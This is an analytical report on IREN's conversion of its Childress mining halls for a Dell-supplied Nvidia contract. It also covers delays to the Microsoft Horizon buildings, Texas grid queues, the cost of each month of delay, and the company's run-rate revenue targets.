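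Nvidia's flagship system after Blackwell, the Vera Rubin rack, needs liquid cooling, so IREN can't put it in these air-cooled halls without a second, more expensive conversion. The Energy Mag reported that IREN wants to add liquid-cooled capacity in 2027 at all three of its British Columbia sites, including the two where it had been swapping miners for GPUs. IREN seems to use air cooling to get old buildings into use quickly and to prefer liquid cooling when it builds from scratch.

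The limitation is less serious if old chips keep their value, and the doubled price of IREN's recent H100 contracts suggests that they do for now. But the Nvidia contract runs until about 2032, when the Blackwell systems will be several generations old.

IREN is also trying to get more computing from each megawatt. According to 金融界, chief financial officer Anthony Lewis said in November that the company uses Nvidia software called Max LPS to install more GPUs than its power supply could run at full load. GPUs rarely all peak together, and when they do, the software slows them down to stay within the limit. Lewis added that Nvidia is studying higher operating temperatures, which would cut the power used for cooling. That would greatly benefit air-cooled halls in Texas.

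### How far the conversion has come

In May 2026, IREN said it was retrofitting an initial 50 MW of air-cooled capacity at Childress. By August it was installing GPUs while the retrofit continued. It plans to convert another 250 MW in 2027.

IREN has not said which halls Nvidia will get, but the 60 MW almost certainly belongs to the 2027 group. The initial 50 MW is too small to hold it. IREN also added the Nvidia revenue on top of its target for the end of 2026, and the plan behind that target already included the initial 50 MW. When an analyst asked in November how much of the 500 MW that IREN plans to add across all its sites in 2027 already had customers, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts gave no total but said that it included Nvidia and a leading AI lab. He also said that the air-cooled work at Childress would go ahead in 2027.

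These figures can be checked against the campus's power supply. In August, Roberts allowed 300 MW of gross power for 200 MW of IT load, the combined size of the four Microsoft buildings. The estimate below applies the same ratio to Horizon 5 and 6 and assumes that each also has 50 MW of IT load.

| Use of power at Childress | Gross MW |
|---|---|
| Horizon 1 to 4 | 300 |
| Horizon 5 and 6 (estimate) | 150 |
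| Air-cooled halls, initial phase | 50 |
| Air-cooled halls, 2027 | 250 |
| **Total** | **750** |

The total matches the 750 MW that IREN has secured, which suggests that the air-cooled figures are gross power and supports reading Nvidia's 60 MW the same way. It also means that Childress will have no spare grid power once IREN completes the 2027 plan. Any later growth there would require a larger connection or more efficient use of the existing one.

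Converting 250 MW in a year is a demanding schedule that requires IREN to finish about 21 MW a month. At that rate, Nvidia's share alone would take almost three months. The initial 50 MW was under way in May and unfinished in August, which is slower than the required rate unless IREN was deliberately working on a small scale. IREN probably needed to start converting the halls for Nvidia before the end of 2026 to serve it in early 2027.

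Lewis said in November that IREN was retiring its mining hardware, which suggests the halls are becoming free, and that it aimed to largely complete the change to AI by the end of December. Empty halls still need more work, however, and as of early December IREN had not reported that the Nvidia halls were ready or that any of the machines were running.

### What the retired miners cost

IREN recorded $450.4 million of impairments in the June 2026 quarter and $638.8 million in the full fiscal year, according to The Energy Mag. An impairment is an accounting charge for assets that are no longer worth what the company's books show. Most of the charge was for mining hardware. The June quarter's charge equals 28% of the price of the Dell order.

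The impairment charge overstates the cost of conversion. IREN had already spent the money on the miners and would not recover it by keeping them in service. The charge also covers the whole company. If IREN's miners drew about 750 MW across all its sites at their peak, the year's impairments come to about $0.85 million per MW, or $51 million for the 60 MW that Nvidia will use. That is about 3% of the Dell price, though later write-offs could raise it.

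IREN mainly gives up the income from mining. Its best quarter of the fiscal year ended in September 2025, with mining revenue of about $233 million. Annualized over the same assumed 750 MW, that is $1.2 million per MW per year, compared with $11.3 million under the Nvidia contract. At that rate, 60 MW of miners would have brought in about $74 million a year, and much less at 2026 Bitcoin prices.

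This difference also changes how IREN uses electricity. At $1.2 million per MW per year, a miner earned about $140 per megawatt-hour, so it made sense to switch off whenever power cost more than that. Nvidia will pay about $1,300 per megawatt-hour and will expect the machines to stay on. IREN therefore loses a cheap way to avoid the most expensive hours on the Texas grid, but the higher rent is enough to cover the added power costs.

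### The Microsoft contract and Horizon 1

The four new buildings serve IREN's $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft, which averages about $485 million a year per building. IREN was targeting a project-level margin of 85% before depreciation, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted that this agreement, under which Microsoft prepays 20% of the contract's value, is the only customer contract IREN has filed. Outsiders can therefore check its terms more closely than those of the Nvidia contract.

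IREN had to raise its building standards for this customer. On the November 2025 call, management said it had "significantly enhanced" the original design so that crews could maintain any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers. This standard, known as concurrent maintainability or Tier 3, requires spare equipment throughout the building, which improves reliability and gives contractors more to install.

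On the November 2026 call, Roberts said Horizon 1 had taken about 14 months from groundworks to a cluster with Exemplar certification, which Nvidia gives to clusters that perform close to its own reference results. He compared this with an 18-month industry benchmark from JLL, a property services company. JLL's figure covers only the construction of a 50 MW data center and leaves out the GPUs.

This is impressive for a company that had never built for a customer like Microsoft. But the comparison slightly favors IREN, because JLL's number is an average, while IREN's comes from one building on a campus that already had land, roads and a working grid connection. If the 14 months ended with delivery in August 2026, groundworks began around June 2025, about five months before the Microsoft contract. IREN gained that time by starting before it had the customer, but then had to improve the design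 during the project.

The 14 months also include a delay. IREN blamed equipment shortages for holding up Horizon 1, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Business Insider's reporting.

Commissioning took much of the time. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, IREN was already commissioning the GPUs in early May, and Microsoft did not accept the building until August. Getting about 19,000 GPUs into service therefore took at least three months after most of the construction was done.

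Horizon 1 seems to have started generating revenue straight away. 金融界 reported that IREN's AI revenue in the September quarter included $65 million from leasing. If all of that came from Microsoft, it equals about 49 days of rent for one building, which is consistent with rent starting in mid-August.

### Microsoft's network change

In February 2026, IREN's management said that all four buildings were on schedule, according to MarketBeat. In August, management still expected to deliver the last two by the end of the year.

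In November, Roberts said delivery would move to January, and quite possibly to the end of February, depending on suppliers. Microsoft had requested its network change after accepting Horizon 1, and the change affected the full 200 MW. The delay also pushed back IREN's company-wide revenue target.

| Building | State on November 5, 2026, according to Roberts |
|---|---|
| Horizon 1 | Delivered in August; network changes requested afterwards |
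| Horizon 2 | Complete, with power, GPUs and fiber in place; Dell commissioning the cluster |
| Horizon 3 | All GPUs on site; all three halls have power |
| Horizon 4 | GPUs due within weeks |

Roberts said the extra work involved new cables, labor and a different method. He said IREN had agreed to it because it wanted to say yes to its customer.

Small changes can still take a long time because technicians may have to reroute thousands of cables and repeat completed tests. Each month of delay on the three unfinished buildings postpones about $121 million of revenue. If the five-year term starts when Microsoft accepts each building, IREN will eventually collect that money, but it has to bear the cost of idle GPUs in the meantime.

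The network change is probably only part of the explanation. ServerNews reported that satellite images from October 21 showed no backup generators or cooling systems at Horizon 4, which are unrelated to Microsoft's network. The research firm Aterio, which analyzed the images, thought the building might miss its year-end deadline, then about ten weeks away. IREN could have installed some of this equipment by the time of the call, but Roberts's update on the building covered only the GPUs.

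Horizon 4 may also beat JLL's 18-month industry benchmark by much less than Horizon 1 did. IREN said in November 2025 that it was speeding up construction of all four buildings. If groundworks for Horizon 4 had begun by then, delivery at the end of February 2027 would mean at least 15 months of work.

### Microsoft's lower spending

In late October, Microsoft reported capital spending of $45.2 billion for the September quarter. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed," but did not name the suppliers. On November 4, the day before IREN's results, The Information reported that delays at Childress had led Microsoft to push back some of this spending, according to Moadel (2026), in *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay*.

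News outlets disagree about what fell by $5 billion. Moadel wrote that Microsoft spent $5 billion less than planned, and that outsiders did not know how much of the gap came from IREN. ServerNews wrote that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. Both could be right if the projects delayed past the September quarter were later delayed past 2026.

Companies often count the value of a long equipment lease as capital spending on the day the lease starts. If Microsoft does that here, each of IREN's Horizon buildings would add at most roughly $2.4 billion to Microsoft's capital spending, a quarter of the contract's value.

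IREN could account for about half of a $5 billion gap in the September quarter if Microsoft had expected Horizon 2 by then, and nearly all of it if Microsoft had also expected Horizon 3. Moving three buildings into 2027 would shift up to $7.3 billion out of the 2026 forecast, more than the entire cut. IREN could therefore have been the main cause, but these figures are not proof that it was.

Aterio's analysis also pointed to delays at Nebius, another company that rents AI computing to Microsoft. About 140 MW of Nebius's capacity for Microsoft in New Jersey could slip into 2027 because of trouble with generator permits.

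Press accounts of the problem at Childress differ from IREN's. International Business Times' *IREN Stock Crashes Nearly 19% to New Low* (2026) described a Bloomberg report that IREN and Microsoft officials had met the week before and agreed on a new timeline that put completion weeks or months later than planned. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) added that wiring at the unfinished site had raised concern and that Microsoft was reviewing its projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that the company adjusts large infrastructure plans as circumstances change. IREN did not comment for that report.

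The two accounts may describe the same work, since Roberts mentioned new cables that Microsoft had requested and the reports described worries about wiring. The accounts differ on whether Microsoft wanted something better than it had ordered or was unhappy with what IREN had built.

Roberts's statement that IREN will pay no penalties supports IREN's version, since a customer with a clear complaint would normally ask for compensation. But the companies had just negotiated a new schedule, and Microsoft could have given up penalties in exchange for something else. The missing equipment at Horizon 4 is also evidence against IREN's version. Most likely, Microsoft did make the request, but at least one building was already behind schedule by then.

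Investors seem to have accepted much of Roberts's explanation. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that IREN's shares fell 17.0% on November 5, before the call, and rose 20.0% the next day, nearly back to their level before the drop. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay itself, because IREN had also announced the contract with the 90% prepayment. Cantor Fitzgerald kept its positive rating but cut its share price target from $99 to $47, and wrote that the quarter had missed expectations on timing.

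Microsoft still has good reasons to finish the project. It has agreed to pay about $1.9 billion in advance, Horizon 1 is in service, and most of the remaining GPUs are on site.

### What the delay means for the air-cooled halls

Many of the problems at Horizon can't recur in the same way in the converted halls, because these need no liquid cooling and already have standing shells and working main power equipment. Microsoft's request concerned one customer's network, and IREN did not say in its November account that the request also applied to the Dell systems for Nvidia.

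The halls also face less political risk. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November and takes office in January 2027, wants an immediate moratorium on data centers. Moadel thought a slower and more expensive approval process was more likely than a moratorium. Either would probably affect new buildings such as Horizon 5 and 6 more than halls that have had power for years.

The main danger for the Nvidia contract is that it now overlaps with the Microsoft project. Under the old schedule, IREN would have delivered the last Microsoft building by the end of December and could then have moved its people to the air-cooled halls. Under the new schedule, it could still be finishing Horizon 2, 3 and 4 in January and February, when it also needs people to work on the Nvidia systems. Those three buildings hold about 57,000 GPUs, at least twice the estimated number in the Dell order.

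Some of the same specialists may have to work on both Horizon 2 and the Nvidia halls. Dell is commissioning the cluster in Horizon 2 and supplying the Nvidia halls. Both projects need technicians who can install and test very large networks, and the cables and switches may come from the same suppliers whose timing Roberts was unsure about. IREN could hire more people, but new crews take time to learn a site.

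If commissioning the air-cooled cluster takes three months, as it did for Horizon 1, machines that arrive in January would be ready in about April. Air-cooled servers are simpler, and IREN can hand over the cluster in stages, so it could start earning revenue from the first GPUs sooner. IREN also expects to apply what it learned from Microsoft's network changes to its other sites. But Nvidia designs AI networks and could ask for its own changes, and IREN has just shown that it will accept a delay to satisfy a large customer.

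## Time-to-compute as a constraint

When IREN announced the Dell order, it described time-to-compute as "today the defining constraint in AI." Time-to-compute is the time from deciding to add computing capacity to having GPUs that a customer can use. IREN sells capacity and owns powered buildings that many rivals lack, so it can charge more if buyers believe that claim.

The claim is hard to disprove because almost any shortage makes customers wait longer. A company's GPUs will be late if it can't get a transformer or a loan. It is more useful to ask which stage delays a project, and that depends on what the company already owns.

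### From grid application to working GPUs

A large new data center in Texas has to apply to ERCOT, the grid operator, for power. In a June explainer, ERCOT (2026) gave the timetable for Batch Zero, the first group of large projects it will study together. Developers had until July 10, 2026 to submit their technical studies. ERCOT planned to tell them in spring 2027 how much power they could have, and to publish a plan for grid upgrades in fall 2027, about 15 months after the submission deadline. Utilities would then still have to build the upgrades.

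Permits usually take less time to get than power, and a developer can apply for them while it waits. For example, a data center with diesel backup generators needs an air permit. Texas's environmental regulator aims to process the simplest kind in about 45 days, but a full review can take most of a year.

JLL's benchmark for building a 50 MW data center is 18 months. Much larger projects don't always take much longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that some developers could go from breaking ground to a gigawatt of capacity in two years or less.

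Electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, or almost two and a half years. A developer therefore has to order one long before the building is ready, and often before knowing how much power the site will get.

GPUs arrive sooner. IREN ordered the systems for Microsoft in November 2025 and was commissioning the first of them by early May 2026, so the first batch arrived within about six months. The last batch had not arrived a year after the order, though IREN also had no finished building for it.

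Once the machines are on site, the time needed for networking and testing varies widely. Elon Musk's xAI said its first Memphis cluster started training in 2024, 19 days after the first rack arrived. IREN needed at least three months for Horizon 1. But xAI was its own customer and could start work before everything was finished, while IREN had to satisfy Microsoft.

| Stage | Typical time | Basis | Dell order |
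|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | About 15 months to an upgrade plan, then construction | ERCOT | Skipped |
| Permits | 6 weeks to most of a year for generators | Texas regulator | Mostly skipped |
| Construction | 18 months for 50 MW | JLL | New shell skipped, conversion remains |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | Up to 2.5 years for a large transformer | Wood Mackenzie | Main transformers skipped, hall wiring and cooling remain |
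| GPU delivery | Up to 6 months for a first batch | IREN's Microsoft order | Remains |
| Networking | Under 3 weeks to start training | xAI | Remains |
| Networking, testing and customer acceptance together | 3 months or more | Horizon 1 | Remains |

Many of these stages overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate the total.

By using existing halls, IREN can have the Dell machines running an estimated three years sooner than if it had started a new site in May 2026. A large new site would almost certainly have missed Batch Zero, which was open only to projects with earlier studies. ERCOT will accept applications for the next batch from summer 2027. If that batch follows Batch Zero's timetable, IREN would learn the site's power allocation in spring 2028. Construction would then take 18 months and commissioning another three, so the site would be ready around the start of 2030.

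However, the Nvidia contract needs only 60 MW, and the batch process applies to sites of 75 MW or more. In an August 20 presentation to the state's utility commission, ERCOT (2026) said that sites between 25 and 75 MW would still connect through their local utilities. In April, 157 data centers and crypto mines of that size were waiting to connect, with a combined demand of about 8,766 MW. If a utility could supply a new 60 MW site by the time the building was finished, IREN would need about 21 months, which is a year longer than it plans to take at Childress. The existing halls therefore save between one and three years.

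### The queue for power in Texas

By June 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 438,000 MW, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. By August, the total was about 474,000 MW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott's data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*.

ERCOT used to study these requests one at a time. It explained that each large new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which ERCOT then had to redo. This happened more often as more developers applied. Studying projects together avoids the problem, but every project then has to wait for the whole batch.

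The queue overstates how much developers will build, because they can request power at several sites and build at only one. ERCOT now asks them to disclose similar requests elsewhere. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) cites an estimate by the energy data company Enverus that 55 projects totaling 21.7 gigawatts (GW) would get into Batch Zero and another 62 totaling 37 GW would probably have to wait for later batches. Together these projects make up only about 13% of the June queue, but they would need more than two-thirds as much power as the whole Texas grid supplied at its record peak, so the shortage is real even if most of the queue is never built.

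ERCOT sorted the projects on September 3, according to Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). A project classified as base load keeps the power allocated to it in earlier studies. A studied load may get all of the power it requested, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. According to The Energy Mag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), one company, Galaxy, had 1.63 GW of its roughly 4.2 GW classified as base load and 2.6 GW as studied load. The studied load included a 700 MW project that Galaxy had submitted as base load.

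Even these classifications are conditional. ERCOT warned in its notice to the market that a project can lose its place in the batch if it fails to meet a condition.

#### The state audit

On August 3, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped approving the start of service for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that no large data center would get approval until after the November elections. ERCOT planned to file its findings on December 10, a week before the commission was due to discuss them, so the pause was set to last at least four months.

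ERCOT counted 17 large sites that were affected by the pause in 2026 and had finished every step of the grid process except this approval. They planned to reach a combined 6,608 MW over five years, nearly nine times the power IREN has secured at Childress.

The audit is good evidence that grid access was holding projects back, but weaker evidence of a physical shortage of power, since the governor's order caused this part of the delay. Developers cause some delays too. ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models of how sites would behave on the grid, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time.

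The longer-term schedule may hold. ERCOT had not asked to move the April 9, 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study results, and Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* identified no imminent effect on that deadline "yet."

The pause probably doesn't affect the Dell machines. ERCOT is auditing sites that have yet to receive power, and IREN has been mining in the Childress halls for years, so its existing connection protects it. The small size of the Nvidia contract makes no difference, because Childress as a whole is far above 75 MW.

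IREN's much larger Sweetwater site also has a good place in the queue. According to 金融界, chief commercial officer Kent Draper said in November that Sweetwater 1 was connected and that both parts of the site had entered the base load process, so their capacity was locked in. His claim was slightly too confident about any part still waiting for power, because ERCOT had not finished checking the projects it had conditionally accepted.

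### Equipment, memory and buildings without power

Some companies try to avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. ERCOT's new rules make this easier by counting on-site generation against the grid capacity a site needs. But buyers also have to wait for gas turbines. The manufacturer GE Vernova said in late 2025 that it had sold nearly all of its production through 2028. xAI got its Memphis cluster running quickly with portable turbines, which cost more to run and brought a threat of legal action over air pollution.

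ERCOT also offers earlier access to customers that let it cut their power when local lines are overloaded. This arrangement suits a Bitcoin miner much better than a company training AI models. A data center with enough batteries or generators could accept the cuts, so companies can spend money to shorten this wait as well.

Memory and storage became scarce too. Micron, one of the three main makers of memory chips, said in December 2025 that it could meet only about half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers. In November 2026, IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said that supplies of hardware, especially memory and solid-state drives, were tight across the industry and that he expected GPU prices to keep rising.

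A storage shortage could delay the Nvidia contract even if Dell has all the GPUs. But these shortages seem to raise prices more than they stop projects. Lewis said that higher hardware costs directly raised the hourly prices of new contracts and that IREN was recovering its investment faster than it had been six months earlier. The Nvidia contract doesn't have that protection unless its undisclosed terms let IREN raise the price.

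IREN's buying also suggests that it was not very worried about getting GPUs. It bought ahead of demand in March 2026, but by November, according to co-chief executive Daniel Roberts, it was deliberately not buying all of its 2027 GPUs in advance. A company that expected chips to be its main bottleneck would normally order early, though IREN also had less money to spare by then.

Large cloud companies had described power and buildings as the bigger problem a year earlier. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in July 2025 that power was the biggest constraint, though chips and server components also caused trouble at times. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast that November that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

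These statements deserve more weight than IREN's, because Microsoft and Amazon buy capacity as well as sell it, and buyers have no reason to talk up the price. But both companies also had a reason to blame supply, since investors would rather hear that a cloud business is growing slowly because it can't build fast enough than because customers have lost interest.

At Childress, Microsoft faced a different constraint than it had earlier. In November 2026, Horizon 2 and 3 had power and GPUs, but Microsoft was waiting for IREN to finish the network, so a new grid connection would not have helped.

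### What a month of delay costs

The Nvidia contract averages about $57 million a month, so each month of delay defers that much revenue. If IREN had borrowed 90% of the Dell price, or $1.44 billion, it would also owe about $11 million in interest each month at 9%, or about $7 million at the 6% rate that Lewis gave for customers with investment-grade credit. A six-month delay would defer about $340 million of revenue and cost $43 million to $65 million in interest.

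If the five years start when Nvidia accepts the machines, a delay means IREN would receive the same payments later, and the cost would be the time value of the money. Discounted at 9% a year, $3.4 billion paid evenly over five years is worth about $2.7 billion on the day service starts. A one-month delay to the whole contract reduces that value by about $20 million. The loan interest measures part of the same cost, so adding it to the $20 million would count that part twice.

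The cost also depends on when the delay happens. If Dell ships a month late, IREN also pays Dell a month later. The delay then postpones only the difference between the contract's $2.7 billion value and the $1.6 billion hardware bill, which costs IREN about $8 million. A delay costs the most if the contract has a fixed end date, because IREN would permanently lose a month of rent.

| Cause of a one-month delay | Approximate cost to IREN |
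|---|---|
| Dell ships late, and the contract still runs for five years | $8m |
| Installation or testing runs late, and the contract still runs for five years | $20m |
| Installation or testing runs late, and the contract has a fixed end date | $57m |

These figures leave out penalties, which IREN has not disclosed, and the running costs that it would avoid while the machines were idle.

IREN therefore has a strong reason to spend money on faster installation. If a technician costs $15,000 a month, $20 million would pay for more than 1,300 technicians for a month. IREN needs far fewer, so wages should not delay the project. A shortage of trained people or missing parts is more likely to delay it.

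Delay may cost the customer even more. In November, IREN's short-term contracts were priced at over $40 million per IT MW per year. If Nvidia had to replace about 54 IT MW at that price, it would pay more than $180 million a month, over three times its rent at Childress. Part of that premium compensates the provider for having to find another customer soon. Even so, some buyers were clearly willing to pay a lot for capacity they could use immediately, which is the strongest evidence in IREN's prices for its claim about time-to-compute.

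Newer chips also arrive during a delay. Roberts expected the first Vera Rubin chips at the end of 2026, shortly before the Dell machines are due to enter service. Nvidia has agreed to rent Blackwell systems for five years, so Rubin's arrival should not reduce IREN's income during the contract. But if the contract starts six months late and still runs for five years, IREN will seek its next customer with machines that are six months older and face more competition.

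That loss could be small. Roberts said Rubin chips would be extremely scarce in 2027, and customers who can't get them will need something else. But if Rubin becomes plentiful while Blackwell machines still lack cables, each month of delay will cost more.

### Is money the tighter limit?

In November 2026, IREN cut its planned spending for the second time in a row, which gave critics of its claim some good evidence. Roberts attributed the cut entirely to the state of financial markets and said IREN would not pursue growth at any cost. The company still had to arrange funding for part of the remaining spending. If time were the only important constraint, IREN would have kept spending to get capacity into service sooner.

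Other signs pointed to tighter markets. EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026) reported that Macquarie had cut its target for IREN's shares from $90 to $55 and HC Wainwright from $74 to $56, alongside Cantor Fitzgerald's cut. This is weak evidence, since analysts often lower their targets after a share price has fallen, but it suggests that IREN would have had to sell more shares to raise the same amount.

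A Goldman Sachs analyst asked on the November call why IREN was spending less while keeping its capacity target for the end of 2027. Roberts said the cut reflected the pace of work on its 35 GW development pipeline, which consists of sites IREN might build on much later. If so, lack of money was slowing those distant projects more than the halls for Nvidia systems. But IREN had a reason to give this explanation, because a cut to its 2027 plans would have alarmed investors more.

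A company can shorten its wait for compute by paying early for transformers or finished buildings, and it will wait longer if it can't afford them. Roberts said that a site needs more capital as it gets closer to producing compute. An option to buy land is cheap, but the land may be years away from use, while a powered building with GPUs is expensive and nearly ready.

ERCOT's rules require some of this early spending. To enter Batch Zero as base load, some developers had to attest that they had dealt with equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive and that they had binding contracts with builders. Developers without the money to do this could lose their place in the queue for power, so a lack of funding may cause some delays that are attributed to the grid.

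There is less evidence that demand was the limit. Customers were agreeing to pay higher prices and to prepay about 90% of the GPU cost, which they would not do if they had plenty of other suppliers. These terms come from IREN, but its reported revenue was also rising quickly.

Many AI companies also depend on investors, which weakens this argument. About a third of IREN's backlog comes from customers without investment-grade credit. If investors stopped funding AI, these customers would have less to spend on computing just as IREN found it harder to borrow. Demand could then fall quickly, and building faster would be of little use. As of November, the prices IREN was getting did not reflect such a fall in demand.

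### Companies with power and companies without it

For a company that needs a large new site in Texas, the evidence supports IREN's claim. Roberts said that anyone starting to look for large-scale power now would easily be waiting into the 2030s. He has an interest in saying so, but ERCOT's timetable leads to a similar date. Money helps such a company less than it helps IREN, because the company can't pay for a faster batch study. It can pay for turbines, look for sites under 75 MW or rent from someone who already has power. Renting is usually the fastest, which explains why a company as rich as Nvidia would rent old mining halls.

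Time still matters to a company that already has power, but other stages cause the delays. At Childress in late 2026, the delays came from the Microsoft network and the conversion of the old halls. Funding was a bigger problem for IREN's later sites, and it could become one for the Nvidia contract if IREN can't borrow enough before Dell's bills arrive. IREN's claim therefore describes its customers' problem better than its own.

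## The run-rate target, from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion and after

When IREN ordered the Dell systems, it raised its target for annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion. The $3.7 billion was the annual rate that IREN hoped to reach by the end of 2026. In the fiscal year to June 2026, it reported $128.8 million of AI cloud revenue, about 3.5% of the earlier target.

### How IREN calculates ARR

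In a July 2026 release about new customers, IREN (2026) defined ARR as the hourly price of its commissioned GPUs multiplied by 8,760 hours, plus a year's revenue from storage and other extras. For example, 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour would bring in $26.3 million a year, and another $0.7 million from storage and extras would bring ARR to $27 million.

If the company only plans to install those GPUs, the $27 million is target ARR. If customers have signed contracts for 800 of them, contracted ARR is $21.6 million. If 300 are in service, operating ARR is $8.1 million.

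Even operating ARR can far exceed recent revenue. If the 300 GPUs entered service on December 1, they would earn only about $0.7 million by the end of the quarter.

The formula also counts every hour of the year, so it overstates revenue from GPUs that customers do not pay for around the clock.

IREN has calculated its ARR figures in different ways. In September 2025, it based its formula on contracted GPUs and did not mention storage. For the Microsoft and Nvidia contracts, it uses average annual revenue, each contract's value divided by five years.

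### What the $4.4 billion contains

IREN listed the three parts of the $4.4 billion target in a footnote to its announcement of the Dell order. The table combines them with the contracted amounts IREN published on May 7.

| Source of revenue | Target ARR | Contracted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Horizon 1 to 4 | $1.9bn | $1.9bn |
| Nvidia, air-cooled halls at Childress | $0.7bn | $0.7bn |
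| Other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress | $1.8bn | $0.5bn |
| **Total** | **$4.4bn** | **$3.1bn** |

IREN warned in a footnote that the total was not fully contracted and depended on timely delivery and commissioning. About $1.3 billion of it, or 30%, had no signed customer. IREN estimated that part from assumptions about GPU models, prices and utilization.

The Nvidia contract was therefore a more certain source of revenue than much of the original $3.7 billion. Adding it raised the contracted share of the target from 65% to 70%.

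The Dell order gave IREN the machines it needed to earn the extra $0.7 billion, but it did not bring in a new customer. IREN could have published the $4.4 billion figure when it announced the Nvidia contract.

#### The overlap in the May 7 figures

On May 7, IREN reported $3.1 billion of ARR under contract alongside a target of $3.7 billion by the end of 2026. A reader would conclude that IREN had contracts for 84% of its target and needed customers for the remaining $0.6 billion.

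But the $3.1 billion included the Nvidia contract, which the $3.7 billion target excluded. Without Nvidia, IREN had contracted $2.4 billion, or 65% of the target. It still needed customers for $1.3 billion, more than twice the apparent gap. Readers could work this out from the components in IREN's footnotes, but the headline made the target look safer than it was.

### How the target changed

In February, IREN's run-rate target for the end of 2026 was $3.4 billion, and it planned a fleet of 140,000 GPUs. The March order raised the target to $3.7 billion.

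| Date | ARR | Type | When IREN expected to reach it | Includes Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $3.4bn | Target | End of 2026 | No |
| May 7, 2026 | $3.7bn | Target | End of 2026 | No |
| May 7, 2026 | $3.1bn | Contracted | Various dates | Yes |
| May 26, 2026 | $4.4bn | Target | $3.7bn by the end of 2026, Nvidia from early 2027 | Yes |
| July 20, 2026 | Over $4bn | Target | End of 2026 | No |
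| August 27, 2026 | $4bn | Contracted | End of 2026 | No |
| August 27, 2026 | $1bn | Operating | Already in service | No |
| November 5, 2026 | Over $4bn | Target | January 31, 2027, possibly the end of February | No |

The July figure was an increase from $3.7 billion. It was lower than $4.4 billion because IREN had gone back to counting only its 2026 capacity.

IREN raised the target in July without adding any power, since both the May and July figures assumed 480 gross MW. Microsoft's payments were already set, so the extra $0.3 billion or more had to come from the other GPUs. Their expected ARR rose from $1.8 billion to at least $2.1 billion, or about 17%. If IREN still planned about 74,000 of these GPUs, the average price rose from $2.78 to $3.24 per GPU-hour.

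Higher prices probably explain most of that increase, since IREN reported stronger pricing in the same release. But some of it could come from counting more kinds of revenue, because the July formula also included storage and extras, which IREN had not mentioned in its May footnote.

#### What IREN counted as contracted

In July, IREN said that about 85% of the new target, or $3.4 billion, was under contract. It did not say whether this included Nvidia, but the new contracts suggest that it did not. They were worth $2.8 billion in total. If they last three years on average, they add about $0.9 billion a year to the $2.4 billion that IREN had under contract in May, excluding Nvidia, for a total of $3.3 billion, or 83% of the target. Including Nvidia would raise the total to about $4 billion, which is more than the $3.4 billion IREN reported.

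By late August, contracted ARR for 2026 capacity had reached $4 billion, and IREN described the capacity as "largely sold out." The $4 billion still depended on IREN's assumptions about utilization and pricing, which is odd for contracted revenue and suggests that some customers' payments may vary with use.

The November revision changed only the date, which IREN moved because of Microsoft's network changes and supplier timing. EconoTimes reported on December 4 that contracts and funding covered the target, although the funding remained subject to conditions.

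### Why the comparable figure is now $4.7 billion

The $4.4 billion target consisted of $3.7 billion from 2026 capacity and $0.7 billion from the Nvidia contract. IREN has since raised the 2026 part to more than $4 billion, so the $4.4 billion figure is out of date and the same sum now gives more than $4.7 billion.

IREN's ARR could reach $4.7 billion in spring 2027 if the company meets its latest schedule and Nvidia's machines enter service soon afterwards. This only updates the May figure. IREN plans to add much more capacity in 2027 and has signed other customers for some of it, so its total ARR could be considerably higher at year-end.

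IREN's backlog is a rough check on the total. The $7.3 billion expected from customers other than Microsoft and Nvidia is about three and a half years of revenue at $2.1 billion a year. This is plausible for a mix of three-year and five-year contracts, although some of the backlog is probably for capacity that IREN will add in 2027.

### The $3 billion still to come

Operating ARR doubled from $0.5 billion at the end of June to $1 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese-language report on IREN's results. Horizon 1 accounts for almost all of the increase, since Microsoft's contract averages about $485 million a year per building. IREN's operating IT capacity also rose that quarter, from 41 MW to 93 MW, and Horizon 1 supplied 50 MW of the 52 MW increase.

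IREN therefore added very little operating capacity for other customers between June and September. It had already reported $1 billion of operating ARR in late August, so that figure barely changed in the last five weeks of the quarter.

To reach $4 billion, IREN has to add about $3 billion:

| Customers | Operating, end of September | Needed for $4bn | Still to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $0.5bn | $1.9bn | $1.5bn |
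| Others, excluding Nvidia | $0.5bn | $2.1bn | $1.5bn |
| **Total** | **$1.0bn** | **$4.0bn** | **$3.0bn** |

The split is an estimate based on Microsoft's average payments, and the rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

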